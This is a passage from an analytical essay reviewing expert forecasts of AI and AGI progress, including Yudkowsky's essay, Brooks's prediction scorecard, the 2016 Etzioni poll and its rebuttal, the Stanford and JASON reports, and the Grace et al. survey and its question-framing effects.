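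He argues that major technologies often "still seem decades away, five years before they show up", even to the people who build them. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, but the brothers flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. In 1942 he oversaw the first such reaction.

Yudkowsky's example from AI is a conference panel where most of the famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, more hesitantly than they had spoken about AGI. One named a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. The other doubted that programs would reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences that require common sense to work out what a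 pronoun refers to.

Yudkowsky argued that researchers who call AGI distant are mostly reporting how hard it would be to build with today's tools. He thought they would feel much the same whether it was five years away or thirty, so the feeling is little evidence of when it will arrive. He claimed that nobody could know AGI was far away, without claiming that it was near.

His historical examples are weaker than they look. Wright told his story in a 1908 speech, recalling a low point after disappointing glider trials. Fermi still gave a chain reaction a 10% chance of working, and his colleague Isidor Rabi told him that this was not a remote possibility if people might die of it. Another physicist, Leo Szilard, had been pursuing the idea since 1933. So the people closest to the work disagreed, as the Go programmers later did.

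Yudkowsky also chose only inventions that arrived. To judge expert claims that something is decades away, we also need cases where such claims were right, and cases where experts said something was close and were wrong. In a MetaFilter thread about the essay, one reader objected that AI had the opposite problem, because people had been saying it was ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. Simon's and Minsky's failed forecasts are good examples. They support Yudkowsky's view that researchers' sense of how far away an advance is is unreliable, but they give no reason to think that AGI is closer than researchers believe. Grace criticised a different part of the essay in 2021, doubting that fire alarms work mainly by making it acceptable to leave.

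The two panellists who answered were right. When the two years ended in early 2019, the best programs scored around 70% on Winograd schemas, and no robot was reliably unloading dishwashers. But programs reached 90% on the schemas before the end of 2019, so the same forecast over three years would have been wrong. The panel's silence is also ambiguous, because Yudkowsky asked them to identify the exact limit of what would soon be possible, where it is hardest to be confident. A researcher can be unsure whether a program will pass a particular language test in two years and still have good reason to think that it won't run a company.

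### Brooks and his scorecard

Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist who passed on the story behind the Maes-Garreau law, worried about the opposite mistake. He argued in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, published in September 2017, a month before Yudkowsky's essay, that people overestimate what technology will do in the short run, though they may underestimate the long run. They see a program do one thing well and assume it has the broad competence of a person who can do that thing. They also expect new inventions to spread quickly, when robots and cars take decades to replace what people already own. Brooks thought both specialists and the public made this last mistake.

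On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and he has reviewed them every year since. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he scored the remaining predictions dated before 2030, some of them before their dates had arrived, and nineteen others remain open.

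| Prediction for the United States | Date | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Electric cars make up 30% of car sales | Not before 2027 | Below 8.5% in 2025 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo, the largest service, was in five major cities in 2025 and planned ten for 2026 |
| Driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up point in one major city | Not before 2032 | Waymo offers this, but Brooks disputes that it is driverless |
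| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | Not before 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one |
| Tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week | By 2026 | Missed, as both companies have paused flights |

Brooks's scepticism about physical machines has a good record, and he often finds that even he expected too much. He now calls his dates for people on Mars "wildly optimistic". But a "no earlier than" forecast is wrong only if the event happens before the stated date, so anyone could get a high score by naming distant dates. Brooks also gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for him.

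He judges his own forecasts about driverless taxis leniently. He argues that Waymo's cars are not truly driverless because staff can send them instructions remotely, and he classes such cases as "hemming and hawing". Yet he counts Waymo-style services when he checks his forecast about fifty cities. By that standard, his forecast that no such service would exist in any city before 2032 was wrong by at least seven years.

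His predictions about software were less accurate. He expected the popular press to be reporting by 2020 that the era of deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, was over. Instead, deep learning produced the language models that drove the next boom. He did better at predicting when a conversational agent would be able to keep track of a long exchange, which he expected in laboratories no earlier than 2023 and in use by about 2025.

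Brooks and Yudkowsky could both be right, because they were mostly forecasting different things. Yudkowsky was concerned with the first time anyone achieves something, which a small group can do suddenly, as the Wrights did. Brooks was mostly concerned with machines that work reliably in ordinary streets and homes, which also requires factories, regulation and customers. Someone could therefore have predicted every delay on Brooks's list and still been surprised by AlphaGo.

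### Brundage's one-year forecasts

Brundage, who studied AI policy, tested whether anyone could forecast AI research a year ahead. In early 2016 he plotted the best scores a single learning algorithm had achieved across several dozen Atari video games and extended the trend. He expected the median score to reach 190 to 250% of a professional game tester's by the end of the year, and the median scores in two DeepMind papers fell near the bottom and top of that range. Shortly before AlphaGo's match against Lee, he gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning and was 90% confident that the score would be 4–1 or 5–0, whoever won. He gave no probabilities for most of his other 2016 forecasts, so he never calculated a Brier score for that year.

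In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), he reported a score of 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 he would have got by always saying 50%. That score includes a forecast he had said he would leave out. Without it, the score is 0.21, and seven of the eleven remaining forecasts came true. His average confidence was 70%, so he should have expected between seven and eight to come true. He was reasonably calibrated, but not very good at telling which forecasts would fail.

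Every time he was wrong, he had overestimated progress. He expected human-level speech recognition on most tests, mastery of the difficult Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an impressive advance in carrying skills from one task to another, and a top-three finish for deep learning in a tournament for programs playing the strategy game *StarCraft*. He blamed two of these errors partly on trusting a few optimistic experts. But some of his forecasts could only be wrong in that direction, because they set a minimum for progress and no maximum.

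He did best where he had a trend to extend. His three forecasts of Atari scores all came true, with a Brier score of 0.12, while the other eight averaged 0.25, the score he would have got by answering 50% every time. But two of the three concerned the same median score, and both were settled by one system, Ape-X, which reached 434% by using much more computing power than earlier systems. The best comparable result with the usual resources was 223%, and he needed 300%. Marc Bellemare, an Atari specialist who helped judge the results, thought that all three forecasts would have failed if every system had been limited to the same computing power. The trend continued because laboratories spent more on computing, much as they had on Go.

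Brundage also gave even odds that an AI system would beat a professional *StarCraft* player by the end of 2018. DeepMind's AlphaStar did so that December.

One person's eleven forecasts can't show how predictable AI research is. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* uses a larger sample from Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts by members of the public. The combined forecasts clearly beat simple baselines on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI and 88 that asked for a number. So people can forecast AI with some skill when the question is precise and the answer arrives soon, which is more skill than one would expect from the silence of Yudkowsky's panel.

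## The 2016 dispute over who speaks for AI research

Researchers also argued about who was entitled to an opinion on AGI. In 2014 Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines far more intelligent than people. He compared humans facing such machines to "small children playing with a bomb", as BioEdge quotes him. The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", and Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, called AI "our biggest existential threat". None of the three did AI research, and many AI researchers thought this was reason enough to ignore them.

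### The complaint about outsiders

Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (May 2015) complained that Musk, Hawking and Gates were raising the alarm although none of them was an AI researcher or had "worked substantially with AI". The writer, who had once briefed Gates on search technology at Microsoft, turned instead to Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI. Etzioni thought the popular fear of AI was wrong because "it equates intelligence with autonomy".

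Pedro Domingos, a machine learning researcher, was blunter. In July 2017 Musk was arguing on social media with Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, who thought fears about AI were unfounded. Domingos sided with Zuckerberg and told *Wired* that many researchers "have tried to educate" Musk, according to *The Fearless Side of the Great Debate* (2017).

The critics had different standards for who was qualified to speak. The writer at Marginal Revolution would apparently have accepted anyone who had done substantial work with AI. Domingos's word "educate" implies that anyone who understood the technology would worry less. In a later essay, *Do AI experts think of AI as an existential threat to humanity?*, MacDonald judged people by their specialism and publications. Ten AI specialists had answered that question on the website Metafact, and eight of them thought such a threat unlikely or extremely unlikely.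 MacDonald left out an eleventh person, whose expertise was only adjacent to AI, and ranked the sceptics by how often other researchers had cited them. Even this stricter test did not produce agreement, because the other two specialists thought the threat likely or near certain.

The complaint was partly fair, because someone who has never built an AI system may not realise how narrow an impressive demonstration is, one of the mistakes Brooks warned about. But the critics applied their standard unevenly. Zuckerberg wasn't an AI researcher either, and nobody on the unworried side seems to have objected. Being good at building AI also doesn't necessarily make someone good at predicting its progress decades ahead.

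### Etzioni's poll of AAAI Fellows

Etzioni asked the experts he trusted. In early March 2016, around the time of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, sent an anonymous question on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* notes that AAAI elects Fellows for significant contributions to AI, usually sustained over at least ten years. The question was when "we will achieve" superintelligence, defined in Bostrom's terms as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from science to dealing with people. Eighty Fellows (41%) replied.

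| Answer | Share | Fellows | Years this covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 | 2016 to 2026 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 | 2026 to 2041 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 | After 2041 |
| Never | 25% | 20 | – |

Etzioni published the results that September in *MIT Technology Review*, under the headline *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. He added the last two groups and concluded that for 92.5% of respondents, superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". One Fellow commented, "Centuries most likely. But not never." Forty-four Fellows gave their names, including Brooks, Peter Norvig of Google, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning.

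Etzioni mainly criticized Bostrom's evidence. *Superintelligence* relied mostly on Müller and Bostrom's poll of four groups for its dates, and the combined answers gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040. Etzioni pointed out that one group had attended a philosophy conference in Thessaloniki and another belonged to the Greek AI association. He objected that Bostrom gave neither the response rates nor the wording of the questions, and did not account for having collected so much of the data in Greece. He also called Bostrom the first "actuarial philosopher", a term he thought nearly contradictory because philosophers deal in concepts and risk assessment requires data.

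Etzioni was right that the sample was odd, but he singled out the wrong part of it. The AGI conference-goers, whom he didn't mention, had made the combined date earlier, and the Greek association had not. He also left out the most cited authors, the group most like his Fellows. The supposedly missing details, the response rates and the questions, were already in Müller and Bostrom's paper.

Etzioni got answers from 80 eminent researchers, more than the 29 Müller and Bostrom got from their list of the most cited, and his response rate was higher. But Fellows earn the title through long careers, so many of them had built their reputations on methods that deep learning was then displacing. And if assessing risk requires training in it, AI researchers are no more qualified than philosophers.

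Etzioni accepted that surveys have limited scientific value, so he also pointed to what AI still couldn't do. His institute had offered $50,000 for a program that could pass the multiple-choice part of an eighth-grade science exam from New York State. Inverse reports that 8,000 teams competed and none scored above 60%. Programs also scored no more than 48% on the Winograd schemas, a test of working out what simple sentences mean. In 2019 the institute's own program, Aristo, scored above 90% on the science questions, and programs mastered the Winograd schemas. Etzioni later drew up a list of warning signs that AGI was near. According to *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a set of notes on it, the list included limited versions of the Turing test such as Winograd schemas, fully self-driving cars, and AI doctors.

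### Dafoe and Russell's reply

In 2016, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of AI's standard textbook, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Dafoe was also a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, but readers can check most of the reply's arguments against published figures.

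They first objected to the headline. Etzioni had not asked the Fellows whether AI was a threat, so their answers could not show that they thought it wasn't. This objection is decisive. The magazine later gave the article a softer headline, but the poll doesn't support that one either.

Dafoe and Russell added that Müller and Bostrom had asked about the threat. More than half of the most cited authors who replied gave at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level AI would be either "on balance bad" or an existential catastrophe. This is weaker evidence than Dafoe and Russell made it sound, because only 29 of these authors replied. More than half may mean only 15 people, and they could include some who expected mass unemployment and nothing worse.

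They also called Etzioni's questionnaire inferior to Bostrom's, since anyone who knew the earlier results could have predicted that most Fellows would choose "more than 25 years". Each Fellow had to pick one broad option, so a Fellow who gave superintelligence a 40% chance by 2041 would sensibly have ticked "more than 25 years", as would one who thought it impossible before 2500. Etzioni would have counted both as placing superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon.

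Russell had chosen "more than 25 years" himself, and was surprised to find his answer used as evidence that he saw no threat. Bostrom would probably have chosen it too, because he had written that the polls he cited did "not have enough probability mass on later arrival dates", meaning that their respondents had underestimated the chance of AI arriving late. Etzioni's majority therefore included at least one of the people he was arguing against, and his way of counting couldn't distinguish researchers who were worried about AI from those who weren't.

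Dafoe and Russell also claimed that the two polls' results were "entirely consistent", and a notice from the Future of Humanity Institute adds that their more detailed analysis found the results similar. It is fair to call the results consistent, because a typical respondent to the earlier poll, who gave HLMI an even chance by 2040, would have fallen into Etzioni's "more than 25 years" category by expecting superintelligence more than a year after that. But the published figures are not enough to show that the results were similar, because the two polls asked about different things. Müller and Bostrom treated superintelligence as something that might follow human-level AI, and defined it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human performance in virtually all domains. The Fellows may also have been more sceptical. A quarter of them said "never", while only 7 of the 170 earlier respondents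 (4%) said that HLMI would never have an even chance of existing. The harder threshold must account for some of that gap, but nobody can say how much.

### Whether concern needs an early date

Dafoe and Russell's most important point was that Etzioni had attacked a claim Bostrom never made. Bostrom had written that it was "no part of the argument" of *Superintelligence* that a big breakthrough was near or that anyone could date one precisely. He argued that if people gave a machine more intelligent than themselves the wrong objective, they might be unable to correct it. Dafoe and Russell compared Etzioni's reasoning to ignoring climate change because its worst effects are more than 25 years away.

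The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had said the same before the poll. It placed HLMI later than AI scientists tended to, but still expressed concern. It argued that making such systems safe would probably take several decades of research and coordination.

This answers Etzioni, but dates still matter. If the safety work takes forty years, AGI in thirty years is an emergency, while AGI in three hundred can be left to people who will know far more about it. So the Fellow who wrote "centuries most likely" had a reasonable ground not to worry yet, but a Fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 did not. Etzioni's poll would have been real evidence on this point if he had divided "more than 25 years" into two or three periods.

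Etzioni had also complained that people who predict doom forget AI's benefits, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell replied that nobody accuses nuclear engineers of forgetting cheap electricity when they study meltdowns. They were right that AI's benefits are no reason to avoid studying its dangers, but the benefits do matter when deciding how much to slow AI down, a question neither side had raised.

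Their last example came from physics. On 11 September 1933 Lord Rutherford called the idea of getting energy from atoms "moonshine", and within a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example is a fair warning to the 20 Fellows who answered "never", but it can't show how often eminent sceptics are wrong because, like Yudkowsky's examples, it involves an invention that was eventually made. It also doesn't support trusting outsiders' forecasts, since Szilard was a physicist too.

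Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said Bostrom had graciously accepted a private apology. He welcomed agreement that claims about AI risk should rest on data and that the media had misrepresented what Bostrom's work implied. On the substance, he said only that they still differed on many details and that "time will tell". He did not defend inferring "no threat" from "more than 25 years", or explain why a question about dates could be used to measure opinion about danger.

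His first period ended in March 2026 without a machine that met Bostrom's definition, so the Fellows were right that none would arrive within ten years. Only six of them chose the second period, which runs until 2041, but AI's recent progress makes that choice look much less eccentric than it did in 2016.

The complaint about outsiders held up less well over time. Dafoe and Russell had already listed Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky among people who had pointed to long-term risks from AI. In May 2023 hundreds of technology leaders and scientists signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as Michigan Public reported in *Experts issue a dire warning about AI and encourage limits be imposed* (2023). The signatories included Hinton, whom Etzioni had named among his respondents. *Existential Risk?*, a sceptical letter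 from the same year, compared the new fears with the earlier warnings from Musk, Gates and Hawking, and conceded that the new fears had "buy-in from prominent scientists".

### The Stanford panel

Two advisory bodies reported on the state of AI in the same months. One, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence at Stanford University, plans to assemble a panel about every five years to assess the field. Its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, came out in September 2016, the same month as Etzioni's article.

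The panel had 17 members and was led by Peter Stone, an AI researcher at the University of Texas. About thirteen worked in AI or robotics, and the others included the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the law professor Ryan Calo. Etzioni and Brooks were members. A standing committee of mostly AI researchers recruited Stone and chose the panel with him. According to Grosz and Stone (2018), in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence*, the members held online brainstorming sessions, drafted the report in one day at an AI conference, and settled its main messages at another. Grosz and Stone mention no outside witnesses.

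The panel "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It saw no machines with lasting goals of their own, expected none in the near future, and wrote that a race of superhuman robots was probably not even possible. But the committee had asked it a different question, which was how AI might change a typical North American city by 2030. The panel studied eight areas, including transport, health care and policing, and its remarks on superhuman machines seem intended to set aside a distraction. Grosz and Stone say that the members deliberately gave little weight to views they considered too optimistic or too pessimistic, because they wanted a sober assessment "by the people at the heart of technological developments in AI". That is a sensible way to write for the public, but it also means that the panel's calm about AGI resulted partly from its choice of which views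 to give weight to.

The panel's view of AI as a set of separate tools has not lasted. It wrote that each application "requires years of focused research and a careful, unique construction", and in 2018 Grosz and Stone still called general-purpose AI "science fiction". Within a few years a single language model could translate, write programs and answer medical questions without having been built for each task. The panel also expected self-driving vehicles to be commonplace soon, but nine years later driverless taxis served only a handful of major American cities. Because the panel underestimated one branch of AI and overestimated another, assuming that AI researchers are always too cautious would not have corrected its forecasts.

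Some readers objected to the panel's narrow membership. Grosz and Stone agreed it had been less diverse in field and geography than they wanted, and blamed the rushed schedule. They said the committee had since added people from the social sciences and humanities and was planning a more inclusive process. The next panel, led by the computer scientist Michael Littman, reported in 2021. It also had 17 members, but about half came from outside AI, including the philosopher Shannon Vallor, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Michael Horowitz. Walsh took part, but Etzioni and Brooks did not. The change suited a study of how AI affects society, but it was not meant to improve forecasts of when AGI would arrive, and philosophers and lawyers have no obvious advantage in making them.

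### The JASON study

The Pentagon consulted a group further from AI research. JASON is a group of independent scientists who have advised the Defense Department for about sixty years, and POGO's *JASON and the Bureaucrats* calls them "physicists and other patriotic eggheads". They choose their own members, which prevents officials from packing the group with political allies, as the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Abides* (2020) points out, but also makes the group hard to assess. According to the Nautilus Institute, no comprehensive list of members exists. The space for authors' names in JASON's report on AI is blank, so readers can't tell how many AI specialists worked on it.

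Secrecy News' *Artificial Intelligence "Jolted" by Success* (2017) brought JASON's report to public notice on 11 January 2017. The report, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), lists the 17 people who briefed JASON over three days in June and July 2016. Nine were university researchers, seven worked for defence or science agencies, and one was Norvig of Google. Seven of the talks had general or human-level intelligence in their titles. Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI, spoke on the first day, and Russell spoke last, on "Prospects for General Intelligence".

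| | Stanford panel (2016) | JASON (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 17, about 13 from AI or robotics | Unnamed, from a group mostly outside AI |
| Who chose them | A committee mostly of AI researchers | JASON itself |
| Outside advice | None described | 17 briefers, mostly AI researchers and officials |
| Subject | AI in a North American city by 2030 | AI and AGI research relevant to defence |
| View of AGI | No imminent threat | No present sign of a revolution |

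The two bodies reached nearly the same conclusion. JASON described AGI as a small research area whose fame was out of proportion to its success. When the Pentagon asked whether the breakthroughs needed for general intelligence had happened, JASON answered, "Generally speaking, no." It advised the Pentagon to spend only modestly on AGI. It also wrote that the supposed existential threats "seem at best uninformed" to "most computer scientists".

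JASON cited no poll for what most computer scientists thought. It quoted the Stanford panel instead, so the agreement between the two bodies is not independent. JASON's summary of opinion also does not reflect the view of Russell, one of the people it heard from, who had publicly argued the opposite two months before the report came out. The Pentagon's instructions to JASON had described a 2015 open letter on AI as the work of "many leading AI researchers and scientists from other disciplines", but JASON named only Hawking and Musk when it discussed the letter in its introduction.

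Motherboard then made JASON's view sound more final with the headline *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, which turned a judgement about current research into one about the future. In the article, the physicist Max Tegmark agreed with JASON that existential threats were unlikely in the near term, although he was one of the best-known people worried about such risks and had co-founded an institute concerned with them. Andrew Owen Martin, secretary of a British AI society, went much further, telling the reporter that AGI was "not even possible".

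Although JASON's members came mostly from other fields, they noticed some things the Stanford panel hadn't emphasised. They wrote that the success of deep learning since about 2010 had been "unforeseen", which should have made anyone careful about relying on the field's expectations for the next ten years. They explained that accuracy improved when the network, its training data and computing power all grew together, and that computing power was the main limit. They also saw that soon only large organisations would be able to do the most advanced research. They were as hopeful as the Stanford panel about self-driving cars, and thought policy was holding the cars back more than technology was.

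JASON concluded that deep learning might affect AGI "only modestly", but in one passage it came close to describing how AI would become more general. A program could identify the people and the accordion in a photograph of a street musician, but it could not discuss whether a passer-by was about to put money in the tip bag. JASON saw no clear line between what programs could already do and tasks like this, which seemed to need general intelligence. It thought it "by no means impossible" that deep learning would manage the question if someone assembled a large enough record of human activity. Companies later trained models on enormous collections of text and images, and those models can easily discuss the tip bag.

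## The 2016 survey of machine learning authors

Grace and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers between 3 May and 28 June 2016, about half a year before JASON's report came out. They asked when AI would match people at many kinds of work, and whether the outcome would be good or bad. Dafoe, who replied to Etzioni that autumn, was one of the five organisers. Some respondents read a summary of Russell's argument that a capable machine may pursue an objective its makers got wrong. Of these, 70% thought the argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem, and 11% thought the problem wasn't real. That is hard to reconcile with JASON's claim that such worries seemed uninformed to most computer scientists. But 63% thought that working on the problem at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in the field.

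The paper was the sixteenth most discussed of 2017 by one measure, according to Wiblin and Harris's (2018) podcast interview with Grace, *How well can we actually predict the future?* Most of the attention went to its forecast dates. Its best-known result is an even chance of HLMI by about 2061, but that date depends heavily on how the organisers worded the question.

### Publication as the test of expertise

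Grace and colleagues wrote to 1,634 people who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, using the email addresses in their papers. Of these, 352 (21%) answered. Grace (2025) explains in *FAQ*, a defence of this survey and its later rounds, that choosing people by where they publish is more transparent than relying on the organisers' judgement of who is an expert. It also keeps enthusiasts from passing the survey around. Conference authors were also doing the research that was then advancing the field.

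But the test excluded engineers who build systems without publishing, economists who study how inventions spread, and people with a record of good forecasts. Grace and colleagues acknowledged that their sample represented machine learning rather than the whole of AI, and suggested that later surveys include robotics and the cognitive sciences. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained that even the 2023 round, which covered six publication venues, omitted the main conferences on AI ethics, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports.

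The median respondent was six years into their career, so many had entered the field as deep learning took off. Two thirds said progress had been faster in the second half of their career than in the first. Respondents were also more junior on average, with 2,741 citations and 8.6 years in the field, compared with 4,528 citations and 11.1 years in a random sample of non-respondents. Grace and colleagues call these differences small, though both are unlikely to be due to chance. The differences probably had little effect on the forecast dates, because neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected HLMI.

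The organisers took more care than earlier pollsters. They left the topic out of the invitation, paid respondents, and kept the survey to about 12 minutes. Before running it, they sat with test respondents and asked them after each question what they thought it meant. Grace told Wiblin and Harris that some people hadn't noticed when a question moved from human-level machines to superintelligence.

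### From three answers to one curve

Grace and colleagues asked for forecasts in two formats. Half the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and the other half gave the chance that it would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports that the 40 was a typo for 50. In either format, each person supplied three points, each a year paired with a probability.

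The organisers then drew a curve through each person's points to estimate the probabilities for all the other years. They used the gamma distribution, whose cumulative curve starts at zero and climbs towards 100%. It has two adjustable numbers, one for its shape and one for its scale, and they chose the values that made the squared gaps between the curve and the three points as small as possible. In the simplest gamma curve, HLMI has the same chance of arriving every year until it does. If m is the number of years until an even chance, the probability of arrival within t years is

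F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

Suppose Ben, an invented respondent, answers 6, 40 and 133 years. A curve with m set to 40 fits his answers well, giving almost exactly 10%, 50% and 90% at those three dates. Suppose also that Ana's curve has an m of 10 and Cal's has an m of 200. Grace and colleagues combined respondents' curves by taking the mean of their probabilities at each date.

| Years from now | Ana | Ben | Cal | Mean | Median |
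|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 16% | 3% | 23% | 16% |
| 40 | 94% | 50% | 13% | 52% | 50% |
| 80 | 100% | 75% | 24% | 66% | 75% |

The mean reaches 50% after about 36 years, which would be the group's forecast, though none of the three people gave that answer. Averaging their own 50% years would have given 83 because Cal's answer of 200 pulls the average up, which is why it makes sense to average probabilities instead. The survey's 2061 is likewise the year in which the mean of several hundred fitted curves passes 50%, and it may differ from the middle respondent's date.

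The gamma curve also assumes that HLMI will arrive eventually. *Forecasting AI Progress* points out that this misrepresents anyone who thinks it may never be built. The assumption has little effect on the combined curve near the dates people gave, but it makes the far end unreliable.

### The forecasts

The combined forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI within nine years and a 50% chance within 45. Respondents also predicted when narrower tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do the task within a year if it chose to. Each person saw four of the 32 tasks at random, so each date is based on answers from a few dozen people.

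| Task | Even chance by | People asked |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at new levels of *Angry Birds* | 2019 | 39 |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 37 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | 30 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | 42 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | 42 |
| Compose a song that reaches the US Top 40 | 2027 | 38 |
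| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | 27 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 45 |
| Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2059 | 31 |

The forecasts for whole occupations were 2027 for truck drivers, 2031 for retail salespeople and 2053 for surgeons. The paper's main chart puts jobs and tasks on one timeline, but AI Impacts warns against ranking them together. A reader could conclude that AI research is far harder to automate than mathematical research, even though the question about AI research covered everything an AI researcher does and the one about mathematics covered only proving theorems.

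Individual forecasts ranged from near certainty of HLMI within 10 or 15 years to almost no chance of it within a century. Respondents seemed unaware of how much they disagreed. More than half of those asked thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about the date. If researchers don't know what their colleagues expect, they can't have been using those expectations to correct their own forecasts.

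Forecasts differed most by where respondents had taken their first degree. Those who had studied in Asia gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America gave the same chance within 74 years. The corresponding figures were 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. After adjusting for gender, citations, seniority and question format, the typical predicted wait was nearly three times as long for the North American group as for the Asian group.

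The difference in optimism depended on the question, though. The two groups agreed almost exactly about truck drivers (10.2 and 10.6 years) but were about ten years apart on surgeons and salespeople. The Europeans were the most optimistic about the automation of AI researchers, predicting it in 80 years, compared with 109 for the Asians. So the regions differed most about distant and general achievements, for which respondents had the least evidence.

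Grace had no firm explanation in 2018. She suggested that American researchers remembered people being laughed at for promising too much, while optimism was more fashionable in Asia, or that AI research in China was going well. If the first guess is right, some of these dates reflect what it is respectable to say. Either way, the combined date depends on how many people from each region published at two conferences in 2015 and answered the emailed survey. Adding more North Americans who shared their region's views would have made the date later without adding any information about AI.

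### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

The median answers show that the half of the sample given fixed years assigned lower probabilities to the same dates than the other half did. The organisers had assigned the two question formats at random, so both halves should have held much the same views and given the same forecasts.

| Event | Within | Asked for years | Asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
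| Truck drivers automatable | 20 years | 90% | 75% |
| Surgeons automatable | 50 years | 90% | 50% |
| AI researchers automatable | 50 years | 50% | 10% |
| HLMI | 40 years | 50% | 30% |
| Full automation of labour | 50 years | 10% | 3% |

The respondents disagreed sharply about whether their own job, AI researcher, would be automatable within 50 years. Half thought this as likely as not, and the other half thought it quite unlikely.

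The effect is weaker for the narrow tasks. Half the respondents were asked how many years it would take for each task to have an even chance of being achieved, and their median answer was exactly ten years for 15 tasks. The other half were asked for the probability within ten years, and their median was below 50% on seven of those tasks, exactly 50% on five and above 50% on three. Respondents were therefore more consistent about things their field was already working on, which is a reason to take the near-term forecasts more seriously than the date for HLMI.

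Grace guessed, without much confidence, that people like to give low probabilities whenever they can. They give a small number each time they are asked about the chance within 10, 20 or 40 years. But when they are asked when the chance will reach 90%, they can't give a low number, so they choose a date that feels far away, such as 50 years from now. If she is right, the question's format determines a good part of the answer, and neither version simply measures a belief that respondents already held.

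Expertise doesn't seem to prevent the effect. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports it among both AI researchers and workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Nobody knows which format gives better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues averaged the two. That is a reasonable hedge, but it improves the forecast only if the truth lies between them.

The effect also matters for interpreting the earlier polls. Grace pointed out to Wiblin and Harris that those pollsters had asked about something like HLMI and requested years at fixed probabilities. Of the four combinations she tried, that one gives the earliest dates. Müller and Bostrom's date of 2040 for an even chance might have been a good deal later if they had named the years and asked for the probabilities.

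### Every task and every occupation

The second inconsistency is larger. While most respondents answered the question about HLMI, a smaller group answered one about the full automation of labour. Grace and colleagues led this group up to it by stages. They asked about the four occupations of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher, then had each person name a job that would be among the last to go, and only then asked about all occupations. (People nominated philosophers, psychiatrists and, to Grace's puzzlement, train drivers.)

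The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of full automation within 122 years, about 75 years later than for HLMI, even though full automation should come no later than HLMI. When respondents were asked how likely each was within 20 years, the median answer was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation. The typical respondent also put the automation of AI researchers 50 years away but the automation of every task, which presumably includes AI research, only 40 years away.

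One of the two explanations Grace offered in 2018 is that the word "task" makes people think of something they can finish in five minutes, while "surgeon" makes them think of hours of connected work with a larger purpose. If so, the HLMI date is too early, because respondents overlooked the hardest part of what they were forecasting. They would have thought better about the later date, but that wouldn't make it reliable. The median respondent expected one of the last jobs to be automated in 100 years but all jobs to be automated in 90, which is a contradiction.

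The other explanation came from an AI researcher whom the organisers interviewed while preparing the survey. He thought people took "human level" to mean the level of a person with no particular skills, and he recommended the question about occupations because he expected very different answers to it. The answers were very different, though that doesn't prove his explanation. If he was right about how people read the term, the two dates don't conflict, because 2061 is a forecast of something much weaker than HLMI as Grace and colleagues defined it. This would also explain why Walsh's AI authors gave the same year under a looser definition.

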